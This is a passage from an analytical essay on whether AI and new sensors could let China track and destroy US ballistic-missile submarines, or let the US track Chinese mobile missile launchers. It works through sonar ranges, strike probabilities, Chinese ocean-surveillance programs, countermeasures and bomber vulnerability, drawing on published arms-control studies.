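| Greenland Sea | 300 m | 60 km | Just over 20 km |
| Philippine Sea | All depths tested | For example, 10 km | For example, 7 km |
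| Sea of Japan | 100 m | 10 km | About 45 km |

Detection ranges usually shrink because the sun and air warm the ocean from above. Sound travels faster in warm water and bends toward colder, slower layers, so more of it curves down and away from sensors near the surface. In both cases where the range grows, the submarine is at 100 meters. Gilli and colleagues expect submarines near the Bay of Biscay to respond by staying deeper, though they would be easier to detect whenever they came up to communicate.

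These results are less certain than they look in the table. Gilli and colleagues used the worst-case scenario for greenhouse gas emissions and kept every other term in the sonar equation constant. They also averaged conditions over 30 years, while a real search takes place in that day's conditions. They found no significant change in the South China Sea or off Tenerife.

In the Philippine Sea, where ranges were already short, a drop in range from 10 kilometers to 7 would halve the area that one sensor covers. With spherical spreading, that is equivalent to losing 3 decibels, which is half of the 6-decibel gain from AI in the earlier example.

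## Could China find enough American submarines to matter?

Finding one American missile submarine would be a great success for the Chinese navy, but a disarming strike would have to destroy nearly all of the eight to ten usually at sea, each carrying about 90 warheads.

### From detection to destruction

China would have to complete four steps against each submarine. First, it must detect something that might be a submarine, such as a faint tone. Second, it must identify the contact as an American missile submarine, because attack submarines, decoys and fishing boats produce contacts too. Third, it must track the submarine, keeping a current estimate of its position until China's leaders order an attack. Fourth, a weapon must reach the submarine and work. If each step had a 90 percent chance of success, China would have only a 66 percent chance of destroying a given submarine (0.9 × 0.9 ×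 0.9 × 0.9).

Tracking is probably the hardest step, because China would have to keep it up for as long as its leaders wanted the option to attack. A day after the last contact, a submarine moving at 10 kilometers an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 180,000 square kilometers. China would need a recent position for every submarine at the same time, so that its weapons could reach them all before any crew received an order to fire.

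China might instead try to sink the submarines secretly, one after another. Crews on patrol avoid transmitting, so their commanders could take some time to notice a missing boat. But the destruction of a submarine is loud. Underwater microphones thousands of kilometers away recorded the sinking of the Argentine submarine San Juan in 2017. The US Navy would probably learn of the first loss or two this way while the other boats were still at sea.

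### The arithmetic for eight boats

Suppose eight boats are at sea and China has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, regardless of what happens to the others. Its chance of destroying all eight is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying them all, China would need about a 99.4 percent chance against each.

| Chance of destroying each boat | Chance of destroying all eight | Average number of warheads left |
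|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 360 |
| 80% | 17% | 144 |
| 90% | 43% | 72 |
| 95% | 66% | 36 |
| 99% | 92% | 7 |
| 99.4% | 95% | 4 |

The averages in the last column are a little misleading, because the warheads on a submarine survive or are lost together. If China has a 90 percent chance of destroying each submarine, there is a 38 percent chance that exactly one survives, with about 90 warheads, and a 19 percent chance that two or more do. China's leaders would therefore have a 57 percent chance of facing retaliation from at least one submarine.

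To reach 99.4 percent against each boat, China would need each of the four steps to succeed about 99.8 percent of the time. If each step succeeded 90 percent of the time, China would destroy all eight boats in only about 3 percent of attempts.

A patient attacker could improve these odds by choosing its moment. If China could track each boat half the time, it would be tracking all eight at once about 0.4 percent of the time, or a day and a half each year. To use such a moment, its commanders would need to be sure that all eight tracks were real and that no ninth boat was at sea. Satellite images of the two American bases would help them count. They would also need a political reason to attack at that moment, and the timing of a crisis over Taiwan would not depend on whether China was tracking all the boats.

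### When one flaw exposes every boat

The 43 percent figure assumes that each submarine's chance of survival is independent of the others'. But all 14 American missile submarines are of the same class, use the same communication systems and sail from one of two bases. If every boat made the same faint tone and China learned to recognize it, all of them would become easier to find. In the extreme case, where the boats either all survive or are all destroyed, China's chance of destroying all eight would be 90 percent, the same as its chance of destroying one.

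A shared flaw makes the most difference when the boats are otherwise well hidden. Suppose China has a 10 percent chance of destroying each of eight boats. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying all eight is one in 100 million. If there is also a 1 percent chance that an unknown flaw lets China find and destroy them all, the overall chance rises to about 1 percent, a million times higher.

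Even if the submarines themselves had no flaw, an attacker who had broken into the Navy's communications might learn their patrol areas and skip most of the search, or might simply block the launch order. China's own systems could also have a shared weakness. If all its tracks passed through one data center and the United States disabled it or fed it false data, China would probably lose track of all eight boats at once.

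The United States exploited this kind of shared weakness during the Cold War. Soviet missile submarines were noisy and left from a few known ports, so American attack submarines could follow them from the start of a patrol. Stefanick quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, who recalled that the Navy could "know exactly where they were". Jeremiah was speaking years later about his own side's success, but his account is the best public evidence that one navy can threaten another's whole missile submarine fleet.

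The US Navy had 96 attack submarines in 1985, and they were much quieter than the boats they followed. China has neither advantage today. Brookes (2026), the head of US naval intelligence, told a commission set up by Congress that China has six nuclear-powered attack submarines and at least two more that carry cruise missiles. It also has more than 50 diesel-electric boats, which are slower over long distances. He expects China to have up to 80 submarines by 2035, about half of them nuclear-powered. China may therefore have enough submarines to follow the American fleet well before they are quiet enough to do so.

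### What has China built?

China has spent at least a decade putting sensors in the seas around it. *No Transparent Ocean Quite Yet* (2017), a US Naval Institute blog post, discusses an observation network for the East and South China Seas. Chinese state television had announced the network, at a cost of two billion yuan ($290 million). Its stated purpose was marine research, though a Chinese scientist said it could also benefit national defense.

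The Blue Ocean Information Network, which a state electronics company is building, is easier to see. *Exploring China's Unmanned Ocean Network*, by AMTI, a project that studies satellite images of Asian waters, identifies floating stations between Hainan and the Paracel Islands and another station on a reef. Plans would extend the network to the rest of the South China Sea, the East China Sea and waters far from China. According to Brookes, the network also includes sonar arrays and uncrewed underwater craft.

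The most ambitious program is Transparent Ocean. Graham and Singer (2025), in *Indo-Pacific security*, describe a five-layer design. Satellites would pick out areas of interest. Buoys and surface craft would relay messages. Gliders and uncrewed submarines would patrol the water below. Seabed stations, linked by cable, would listen and recharge the uncrewed craft. AI in a computing center called the "Deep Blue Brain" would combine the data and pass targets to Chinese forces.

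How much of this works is unclear. Graham and Singer cite as an early demonstration an August 2025 exercise in which the Chinese and Russian navies shared tracks and ocean data in real time. But sharing data between friendly ships is much easier than following an American submarine through five layers of sensors. Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, judges that Transparent Ocean is still in research and prototyping, and thinks full transparency is unlikely because communicating underwater is difficult.

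The difficulty of sending data from sensors limits what AI can do. Graham and Singer explain that optical links need clear water and precise aim, cellular signals weaken with distance from the coast, and sound carries poorly through cluttered coastal waters. A seabed cable can carry all the raw recordings that AI would combine, but only from fixed sensors close to shore, not from a drone in the middle of the Pacific.

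Ships and aircraft fill some of the gaps. Erickson (2026), of the US Naval War College, reports that China has launched seven ocean surveillance ships of a new class since 2017 and has developed a patrol aircraft for hunting submarines. But he also reports that Chinese naval experts believe their knowledge of ocean conditions lags well behind the US Navy's, and he says China's armed forces may struggle to combine data from different sources quickly. He does not expect any of China's detection technologies to shift the undersea balance in the near term.

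China is gathering more data about the ocean. A Reuters investigation, republished as Baird Maritime's *China charts ocean floor for potential US submarine conflict*, tracked 42 Chinese research vessels over more than five years. At least eight had mapped the seabed, and another ten had carried mapping equipment. The vessels surveyed waters near Guam, Hawaii, Wake Island and Alaska. China has also placed hundreds of sensors, buoys and seabed arrays in the Pacific and Indian oceans. The pace may still be rising, as TaiwanPlus' *Chinese Research Vessels Operating More Frequently in Pacific* reports growing activity between January and August 2026.

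A map of the seabed helps a navy predict how sound will travel, and so decide where to put its sensors and how to interpret what they record, but it does not show where submarines are. The surveys would also help Chinese submarines hide, and some serve fishing, mining or climate research. The areas Reuters lists do not include the approaches to the missile submarine bases in Washington State and Georgia.

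### The claim that AI leaves a submarine a 5 percent chance

The boldest Chinese claim about AI and submarines is that an AI system for directing a submarine hunt can cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5 percent. *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%*, Chen's report in the South China Morning Post, attributes the figure to a study published in August 2025 by a team led by Meng Hao, an engineer at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute. The system uses data from sonar buoys that helicopters drop, underwater sensors, radar, and measurements of temperature and salinity.

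The figure comes from computer simulations. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) reports that the AI located its target in about 95 percent of runs and could respond when the submarine zigzagged or used decoys or drones. Locating a submarine in a simulation is a smaller achievement than destroying one at sea, and the result depends on how quiet and evasive the programmers made the simulated submarine.

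Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal examined the claim in *Chinese Submarine Warfare* (2025), written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank. They point out that the simulation assumed many layers of linked active and passive sensors. Such a system would presumably also need detailed data on how the target submarine sounds. They conclude that the result supports the idea of using AI to run a dense sensor network but does not show that China has one. Because the system needs so much hardware in the right place, they expect it to work mainly in narrow passages or in waters that China already controls.

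Black and Kaushal do not dismiss the idea and compare it to Atlantic Bastion, a British plan for a similar network. Paul Schmitt of the US Naval War College told DW that AI could make submarine hunting more successful by sorting data for human decision-makers, but he considered a fully integrated system an optimistic goal for now.

Even if the 5 percent claim is correct, China could not count on a disarming strike. If China had a 95 percent chance against each of eight boats, at least one would survive about a third of the time. The 95 percent also applies only where the sensors are already in place. If a given submarine had a one in ten chance of being in such an area, China's chance of locating it would be 9.5 percent.

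### Near China and in the open ocean

Whether American submarines enter those areas depends on their mission. In a war over Taiwan, attack submarines would have to work close to the Chinese coast, inside the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to Borneo. Missile submarines do not need to, because their Trident missiles have a range of more than 12,000 kilometers and Hawaii is only about 8,000 kilometers from Beijing. A Chinese think tank cited by Asia Times counted at least 11 American attack submarines in the South China Sea in 2024, and only one missile submarine.

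The difference in area greatly affects how long a search takes. A ship that detects any submarine within 10 kilometers and moves at 20 kilometers an hour would sweep a strip 20 kilometers wide, covering 9,600 square kilometers a day. A hundred such ships would need 21 days to sweep 20 million square kilometers of open ocean once.

One sweep is not enough, because a moving submarine can slip into an area that the ships have already searched. Stefanick explains that a search for a moving target behaves largely like a random process. If T is the time needed to sweep the area once, the chance of having found a particular submarine after time t is:

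P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

The chance is 63 percent after one sweep. Reaching 95 percent takes about three times as long, and 99.4 percent about five times as long. The table assumes a hundred ships searching 20 million square kilometers. Its shorter range is the earlier estimate for an illustrative sonar against an American submarine.

| Detection range | One sweep | 95% chance of finding a given boat | 99.4% chance |
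|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 21 days | 62 days | 105 days |
| 1.8 km | 116 days | 347 days | 585 days |

American patrols average 77 days. In three of the four searches for a particular boat, the boat would probably return to port before the searchers reached the required confidence. The searchers would also have to keep tracking every boat they had found, which would leave fewer ships for the search. The calculation assumes that there are no false alarms and that the submarine's crew does not try to avoid a hundred ships, even though it could probably hear them approaching.

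The same force would do much better close to China. The South China Sea covers about 3.5 million square kilometers, so a hundred ships would have a 95 percent chance of finding a given submarine there within about 11 days. Straits are even easier to monitor because a barrier of sensors only has to span the gap. The Miyako Strait is about 250 kilometers wide, so 13 sensors with a range of 10 kilometers could cover it, or 70 with a range of 1.8 kilometers, compared with tens of thousands for the open ocean.

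American officials expect China's gains to come in these waters. Vice Admiral Seif, who commands the US submarine force, writes in *Preserving America's Undersea Advantage in the Indo-Pacific* (2026) that China's sensors will likely cause "a narrowing of the stealth margin", especially near narrow passages, rather than make the ocean transparent. He was asking Congress to invest in the force, so he had reason to stress the danger, though he also had reason not to reveal any weakness. He notes that nobody can verify from open sources how well the Chinese systems perform. Brookes thinks that by 2040 China may credibly challenge American dominance of the region undersea. That would be serious for Taiwan but would still leave American submarines most of the Pacific to operate in.

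American submarines in the Atlantic would be harder for China to reach. Somewhat more than 60 percent of American missile submarine patrols are in the Pacific, so about three of eight boats at sea would typically be in the Atlantic, with some 270 warheads. That is more than Britain has in total, and China would still face them if it found and sank every American submarine in the Pacific. New York is about 11,000 kilometers from Beijing, so Tridents could reach China from parts of the western Atlantic. Brookes considers routine Chinese submarine deployments to the Atlantic only a possibility by 2040.

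Cote called fears of transparent oceans unfounded, but only from the American perspective. Geography is a good reason to limit the claim this way. Chinese missile submarines patrol confined seas near American allies, and Stefanick thinks they depend on ships, aircraft and mines to keep anti-submarine forces away. American missile submarines can hide without escorts in tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean.

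### Could China follow the submarines from port?

China could avoid searching the open ocean by waiting outside American bases and following each submarine as it left, but it would need a new pursuer for every departure. Passive sonar usually gives only a target's direction, so a pursuing submarine would have to maneuver to estimate the distance. Stefanick concludes that it would need to be faster than its target while staying quiet enough to avoid detection. Chinese submarines are noisier than American ones, so the American crew would probably hear its pursuer first.

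Uncrewed underwater craft might change this. According to Horowitz, China is testing two designs about 40 meters long, with a claimed range of 18,500 kilometers. The largest American craft, the Orca, is 26 meters long and has a range of 12,000 kilometers. CSIS's *Building Undersea Power* also mentions the tests, which took place off Hainan, and a new Chinese drone aircraft for hunting submarines.

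Baker (2024) says in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* that the United States should assume uncrewed craft will eventually be able to track its missile submarines. Such craft are cheap, put no crew at risk and are hard for a submarine to hear. The submarine could search for them with active sonar, but that would reveal its position. Baker also expects designers to improve uncrewed craft faster than navies can improve submarines, which stay in service for decades.

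Stefanick doubts that uncrewed craft can reliably follow missile submarines in the next decade or two, partly because they lack the endurance. The new Chinese designs have a claimed range of 18,500 kilometers, which weakens that objection. At 10 kilometers an hour, a craft with that range could travel for 77 days, the length of an average American patrol. But China has not shown that the craft can travel so far, and a pursuer that keeps speeding up to maneuver would run out of energy sooner. A craft with diesel engines, which some of China's smaller designs have, would also need to come near the surface for air.

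A drone is too small to carry a sonar array as large as a submarine's, so it would have to stay close to a quiet boat, perhaps within a kilometer or two, for weeks. To report a position, it would have to surface or send sound through the water, and either could give it away. It would depend on the same poor links to receive an order to attack at the same time as the other drones. Baker acknowledges that energy storage and sonar need to improve, but does not estimate by how much.

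Stefanick thinks a simpler idea, attaching a tracking device to the submarine's hull, is very unlikely to succeed. Someone would have to attach the device in a guarded port or during departure, and an underwater robot inspecting the hull could find it. American forces could probably also detect any signal strong enough for distant Chinese forces to receive.

### How could the United States respond?

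Quieter submarines are harder to find by any of these methods. Stefanick thinks the current Ohio class are probably the quietest nuclear submarines in the world, and expects the Columbia class to be even harder to detect. The Navy has not published how much quieter the Columbia class will be, but a 6-decibel reduction would cancel the 6-decibel gain from AI in the earlier sonar example. Stefanick adds that quieting eventually stops being useful, because a submarine that is already hard to hear at 2 kilometers gains little from being hard to hear at 1 kilometer.

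The Columbia fleet will have two fewer boats than the Ohio fleet, with about 72 warheads per boat at today's average loading. If China had a 90 percent chance of destroying each boat at sea, having seven at sea instead of eight would raise its chance of destroying them all from 43 to 48 percent. But if the Columbia's quieter design cut China's chance against each boat to 80 percent, its chance of destroying all seven would fall to 21 percent, so the quieter design would help more than an eighth boat. Until the Columbias arrive, the Navy has to rely on aging Ohios, which need skilled maintenance to stay quiet.

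The Navy can also hunt the pursuers. A submarine that suspects it is being followed can lead its pursuer past friendly sensors, a practice that Cold War analysts called "delousing". Even if the submarine suspects nothing, American sensors are more likely to detect a pursuer the longer it searches near the American coast. If the sensors' chance of detecting the pursuer in any short period is a, and the pursuer's chance of finding the submarine in that period is b, then the chance that the sensors succeed first is a/(a + b). If a is three times b, the sensors succeed first three times out of four. If eight such searches were independent, the chance that China's pursuers would succeed first in all eight would be about 1 in 65,000.

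The United States' next options would depend on whether it was at war with China. In peacetime it could warn its submarine, drown out the pursuer's sonar with noise or perhaps recover an uncrewed craft. The Philippine Coast Guard has already found a Chinese-made one in the South China Sea. Sinking a crewed Chinese submarine would be an act of war.

Decoys can make submarines harder to identify. If each of eight submarines had three decoys that sounded exactly like it, China would have to track and attack 32 contacts or guess which eight were real. Small decoys run on batteries and could not accompany a submarine for a whole patrol, so they would be most useful in a crisis or near port. Baker expects uncrewed craft to adapt to such tactics faster than submarines can.

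In a war, the United States could attack the network by jamming its links, cutting cables or destroying floating stations. Stefanick expects tracking to deteriorate quickly as a side loses sensors and communications. China would therefore probably be best able to track submarines before the fighting began. That favors a surprise attack over a disarming strike late in a long conventional war.

### Boats in port

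The arithmetic for boats at sea does not apply to the four to six usually in port, because one successful attack on a base could destroy every boat there. Those four to six boats would carry 360 to 540 warheads if all were fully loaded, but any in long repairs would have no missiles aboard.

Submarines are also exposed as they leave port, because they travel on the surface until the water is deep enough to dive safely. The Navy escorts them with armed vessels. Brookes reports that Chinese concepts for uncrewed craft include the possibility of attacking submarines as they depart. China would have to place those craft off the American coast beforehand, and the United States could uncover the plan by finding even one.

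With a few days' warning, the Navy could send some of the boats in port to sea. Increasing the number at sea from eight to ten would reduce China's chance of destroying them all from 43 to 35 percent, again assuming a 90 percent chance of destroying each one. With 12 at sea, it would be 28 percent. How many could sail depends on the shipyards, because boats waiting for repairs would stay in port, where they would be easy targets even if China's sonar were poor. Seif asked Congress to reduce maintenance delays across the submarine force.

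## Can AI track mobile missiles, and whose deterrent would that threaten?

A mobile launcher (TEL) should be easier to find than a submarine, because it is a large truck on a road and both light and radar can reach it. The blogger pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the sensors needed to track launchers are already mature and that AI would help only marginally. The United States has no mobile land-based missiles, so any breakthrough in tracking them would mainly threaten China and Russia.

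### How a mobile launcher survives

In peacetime, China and Russia keep most of their launchers in known garrisons, where one warhead could destroy several launchers. In a crisis, crews would drive them out and hide them in tunnels, in forests or under cover.

In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) distinguishes two ways to protect missiles by moving them. Launchers can keep moving during a crisis, so that an attacker who knows where one was must fire several warheads to cover everywhere it might have gone. Or they can move from time to time in peacetime and hide at new sites, so that the attacker doesn't know where they are. The first method can work even against an attacker with good satellites, but the second fails if the attacker sees the launchers move.

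Li estimated from photographs that the launcher for China's DF-31 missile is 18 meters long and 2.5 meters wide and weighs about 56 tonnes loaded, close to the legal limits for Chinese trucks. Li infers that China may have accepted a smaller warhead and a shorter range so that the missile could travel on ordinary roads.

A launcher can also hide among other traffic. Fetter and Sankaran describe a 1980s Soviet program to put an ICBM in a vehicle that looked just like a common semi-truck. It would have been indistinguishable from the hundreds of thousands of real trucks, even in the sharpest satellite images.

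### How quickly does a sighting go out of date?

A launcher moving at 60 kilometers an hour can be anywhere within 15 kilometers of its starting point after 15 minutes, a circle of about 700 square kilometers. After 30 minutes the circle is four times as large, because its area grows with the square of the time.

The table shows how many warheads an attacker would need to cover every place the launcher could have reached, assuming one warhead can destroy any launcher within 3 kilometers. The real numbers would be higher, because the table leaves out the overlap needed to avoid gaps.

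| Time since the last sighting | Area, if it can go anywhere | Warheads for that area | Warheads if it must stay on one road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 707 square km | 25 | 5 |
| 30 minutes | 2,827 square km | 100 | 10 |
| 60 minutes | 11,310 square km | 400 | 20 |

Fetter and Sankaran similarly estimate that an attacker would need several to a dozen warheads against a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen if the launcher could use other roads or leave the road.

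The time in the table includes the attacking missile's flight. Li assumes 14 minutes for an American submarine-launched missile fired from 4,000 kilometers away, and missiles fired from farther away take 20 to 40 minutes. So even if the United States knew a launcher's exact position at the moment it fired its own missile, roughly the first or second row would still apply. China has about 132 mobile ICBM launchers. Attacking them all would take 660 warheads at five per launcher, or 3,300 at 25 per launcher, which is nearly twice as many as the United States has deployed.

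In 2007 Li concluded that the United States could destroy all of China's mobile ICBMs if it knew where they were at the start. But he assumed China had only 20, and based on the figures above, destroying 20 launchers would take between 100 and 500 warheads.

The United States could reduce these numbers by updating a missile in flight with the launcher's new position. According to Fetter and Sankaran, it has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive such updates because an enemy might block the updates or even divert the warhead. Present warheads also cannot maneuver after the missile releases them, about ten minutes after launch. Better tracking would therefore be much more useful with a new kind of missile.

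Real launchers can rarely move in every direction. A 56-tonne vehicle needs firm roads and strong bridges, and it may have to drive slowly. Mountains hide a launcher from some satellites but have fewer roads for it to use. Dense road networks offer more routes, but they are mostly in populated areas, where a government may not want to drive nuclear weapons.

### What can each sensor see?

| Sensor | What it can contribute | Main limits |
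|---|---|---|
| Optical satellite | Detailed pictures that help identify a vehicle | Darkness, clouds, opaque covers |
| Imaging radar satellite | Pictures of parked vehicles, day or night and through clouds | Mountains, metal mesh, jamming |
| Moving-target radar satellite | The position and speed of moving vehicles | Vehicles that stop or move slowly |
| Drone | Close and repeated views | Air defenses, slow arrival |
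| Ground sensor | Sound or pictures of passing vehicles | Discovery, coverage of only a short stretch of road |
| Signals satellite | The location of a radio transmitter | Radio silence, landlines, decoy transmitters |

Several companies sell satellite images with a resolution of 25 centimeters or better, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York. At that resolution, Li's DF-31 launcher would be about 72 pixels long and ten wide. Planet, an American company, photographs the whole Earth every day at a resolution of 4 meters, which would make the launcher about four pixels long and less than one wide. Optical satellites can confirm what a vehicle is, but they cannot follow it through the night. Darkness and cloud limit their view of the ground to about 30 percent of hours on average.

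Tracking therefore depends on radar. Moving-target radar uses the Doppler effect, the change in a wave's frequency when it reflects off a moving object. A satellite travels so fast that a truck's own motion changes the signal very little. The Canadian satellite RADARSAT-2 still detected cars moving as slowly as 8 kilometers an hour. When a launcher stops, the radar has to find it again in an ordinary radar image.

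Continuous coverage takes many satellites. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2007 Congressional Budget Office study of 21 large radar satellites, which would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and operate for 20 years. They could have imaged a given area only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Raising that to 75 percent would have taken 88 satellites.

Radar satellites have since become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5 million to $10 million each, although each can survey only about a hundredth as much ground as the large ones in the 2007 study. Matching the survey rate of those 21 satellites would take about 2,100 small ones, which would cost $10 billion to $21 billion, excluding launch. This assumes that small radars can detect slow vehicles as well as large radars can, which may be too optimistic because a large antenna is better suited to that task.

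According to Pimpale, radar satellites now pass over a given region about every 30 minutes, and the United States plans to start launching a constellation of satellites in 2028 to detect moving targets. A missile crew that knew the satellites' orbits could drive up to 30 kilometers between passes and park under cover before the next one. This would work until the gaps between passes shrank to a few minutes.

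Drones and ground sensors could fill some of the gaps, but an attacker would have to get them deep into China. Chinese air defenses could shoot down many of the drones, and flying them over China in peacetime would violate its airspace. If a Chinese patrol found one hidden sensor, it would probably search the rest of the road. An intelligence agency might also collect video from civilian dashboard cameras, but only on roads that civilians use.

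### What would AI add?

AI can search far more images than human analysts can, and it can decide whether two sightings show the same vehicle.

An AI system searching for mobile launchers must distinguish them from many ordinary trucks. Suppose there are 132 launchers among 500,000 trucks, and the system recognizes 99 percent of the launchers but mistakes one truck in 1,000 for a launcher. It would flag about 131 launchers and 500 trucks, so only about one flag in five would be correct. Checking a second image would remove many of the errors, but a truck that looks like a launcher in one image will probably look like one in the next.

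An attacker could avoid this problem by following each launcher from the moment it left its garrison, but the AI would then have to track it without interruption. If the system had a 99 percent chance of keeping track of a launcher through each ten-minute period, after a day it would still be following only about 23 percent of the launchers, or 31 out of 132. To keep track of 95 percent for a day, it would need a success rate of about 99.96 percent in each period. Junctions, tunnels and traffic jams would cause most of the losses, and crews would also try to confuse the system there.

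Combining different sensors makes hiding harder. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence* argues that radar satellites can find an object and optical satellites can then identify it, so concealment has to defeat both at once. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert quoted by Inside Science, questions whether anyone could combine so much data very reliably and deliver it in time for commanders to act.

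The AI would also have to work on its first real attempt. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a country may never use all its countermeasures in peacetime exercises. The attacker would then have trained its software on launchers that were not hiding as well as they could, and would have little chance to learn from mistakes before a nuclear war began.

### Is concealment failing?

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) make the best-known argument that nuclear arsenals are becoming more vulnerable. They argue that countries have protected their nuclear weapons mainly by hardening or hiding them, and that technology is undermining both methods. More accurate missiles threaten hardened silos, while better remote sensing threatens anything that relies on concealment. They conclude that deterrence is neither automatic nor permanent, and that the United States should improve its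 counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal.

Fetter and Sankaran agree that constant surveillance could threaten forces that depend on hiding, but they think a capable country should be able to counter that surveillance. They are less sure that the country's leaders would trust concealment enough not to add weapons.

MacDonald's doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek* (2021), tested the radar part of the argument by simulating satellite constellations and the attacks they would support. He found that tracking launchers would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. He judged the system unlikely to undermine mobile missiles, because cheap or already available countermeasures could defeat it. Cheaper satellites have since weakened his argument about cost, but not the one about countermeasures. In a seminar summary, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), MacDonald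 says that other researchers greatly underestimate how hard launchers are to track because they assume the crews will operate them badly.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how well the defender will hide its launchers. Lieber and Press argue persuasively that hiding has become harder, and a country that leaves its launchers in garrison or moves them carelessly could lose most of them. But an attacker could not assume that China would be careless in a crisis, when it would have strong reason to hide them well.

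Militaries have had mixed success hunting mobile missiles in war. In 1991 the United States and its allies flew about 2,400 sorties searching for Iraq's mobile Scud missiles. According to the Atlantic Council, they observed 42 of 88 launches, got within range to attack in only eight cases and had no confirmed kills. Israel did much better against Iran in 2025. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports that Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's force, after years of intelligence work that included smuggling drones into the country. Iran's first two waves contained 150 missiles, and later waves contained only tens.

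That was a great success for a conventional war, but in a nuclear war, an attacker who destroyed a third of the launchers would still face the other two-thirds. Israel also had agents inside Iran's missile forces, so its campaign is weak evidence of what satellites and AI could achieve on their own.

CSIS also simulated an American first strike on China's forces, using a model that the Chinese arms control scholar Wu Riqiang developed in 2020. CSIS found that very few mobile ICBMs would survive a strike in peacetime. If China were on high alert in the 2030s, with a considerably larger mobile force, at most 22 launchers would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads. The result assumes that American surveillance keeps improving. It also assumes the detection probabilities, which are in dispute, so it shows what better tracking would do to China's forces but not whether the United States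 can achieve it.

Even that outcome would leave China with nearly 30 warheads of 425 kilotons each. CSIS thinks it would be dangerous for the United States to try to exploit its advantage, because US forces would need to hold many weapons in reserve against Russia and could not count on controlling the skies over China while their aircraft searched for launchers.

### Countermeasures, and the replies to them

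China's easiest defense is to move its missiles when no satellite is overhead. The United States could respond by launching more satellites, or dummy satellites that force missile crews to take cover more often.

China could also cover some roads with metal mesh, which blocks radar if its holes are small enough, much as the mesh in a microwave oven's door keeps the microwaves in. An optical satellite could see through the mesh, so China would have to add opaque fabric. pimpale thinks China could do this within months. The United States could respond with satellites that use lasers to detect exhaust gas leaking from the covered roads, though these would need better lasers and sensors than today's. China could then switch off the launchers' engines, seal and ventilate the covered roads, or build electric launchers, at growing expense.

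An attacker could also destroy launchers in mesh tunnels without better sensors, because satellites can see where the mesh runs and it gives no protection from a blast. pimpale imagines a few hundred miles of covered road on government land. If 480 kilometers were covered, 80 warheads spaced 6 kilometers apart could destroy every launcher inside, again assuming that each warhead destroys launchers within 3 kilometers. Attacking 132 launchers dispersed on separate roads would take at least 660 warheads. So China would do better to use covers as hiding places along many roads than to keep its launchers in one long tunnel.

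Decoys avoid this problem. If China built three convincing decoys for each launcher, an attacker would have to follow and destroy 528 vehicles instead of 132. Each decoy needs a crew and has to behave like a real launcher, which limits how many China could run. Decoy radio transmitters are much cheaper. Fetter and Sankaran say a country could deploy hundreds for each real one, and that generative AI could produce false messages that are hard to tell from real ones. AI would therefore help the side hiding missiles as well as the side searching for them.

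Jamming is riskier because a jammer can drown out the radar's signal but gives away its own position. To keep jammers from revealing where its launchers are, China would also need jammers in many places where it had no launchers.

### Whose deterrent would better tracking threaten?

China depends heavily on mobile launchers, which an enemy would have to find before striking them. About 188 of its roughly 480 warheads for missiles that can reach the continental United States are on mobile ICBMs. Its new silos may be partly empty, and its submarines are noisy. Russia also has mobile ICBMs, but its arsenal is much larger and its submarines are quieter. American silos are fixed, so the ability to track mobile launchers would not help China attack them.

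An American lead in tracking would therefore make China's retaliation less certain, but American retaliation would be almost unchanged if China led. China could put AI to better use protecting its own launchers, for example by predicting when satellites will pass or designing decoys that fool American software.

In *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China*, the Chinese researchers Li and Wu (2024) also describe a competition in which China makes its missiles mobile and the United States develops sensors to cancel that advantage. They argue that the American ability to limit damage depends more on intelligence than on the number of warheads, and that changing either arsenal by half would make little difference. This argument is strongest for hidden launchers, because adding warheads does not help destroy a target nobody has located. Once the United States had found the launchers,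 the number of warheads would matter more, because each launcher might take five or 25 to destroy.

### Could China track American bombers and command posts?

The closest American equivalent to a mobile launcher is a bomber that has dispersed to another airfield. Fetter and Sankaran list bombers and mobile command posts among the systems that persistent surveillance could endanger.

A parked bomber is easier to track than a missile truck because a sighting stays valid until the bomber takes off. Bombers also need runways, and China already knows where those are. Suppose the Air Force dispersed its bombers to 30 of 100 suitable airfields. Without tracking, China might aim two warheads at each of the 100, or 200 in total. With tracking, it would need only 60. China could therefore attack the bombers without better surveillance, but it would need more warheads. The Air Force could respond by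 moving the bombers again before China could observe and strike them.

Clouds would often hide US submarine and bomber bases from optical satellites, but not from radar satellites. Using 2021 weather data, Fetter and Sankaran found that two US submarine bases and two US bomber bases were all visible at the same time for only 64 hours of the year.

Once a bomber is in the air, tracking it is much less useful to an attacker with ballistic missiles. At 800 kilometers an hour, the bomber could be anywhere in an area of about 500,000 square kilometers after half an hour. The same applies to the airborne command posts that would replace destroyed ground stations. Unlike bombers, which can largely avoid transmitting, command posts have to transmit to do their job, and several satellites together can locate a transmitter. Short bursts, changing frequencies and laser links would make that harder.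 But even if China located the aircraft, a ballistic missile aimed at its position would arrive long after it had left. China would need fighters or air-defense missiles within reach, or would have to destroy the airfields and tankers the aircraft depends on.

The more immediate danger to bombers and command aircraft is an attack before they leave their bases. Fetter and Sankaran warn that an enemy that saw crews preparing to disperse might attack at once, while the aircraft were still in one place. It would not need satellites to hit them there. In 2025, after 18 months of planning, Ukraine used small drones hidden in cargo trucks to attack about 40 Russian aircraft at their bases. CSIS says the attack showed that American bombers severely lack defenses.

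### How might China respond to better American tracking?

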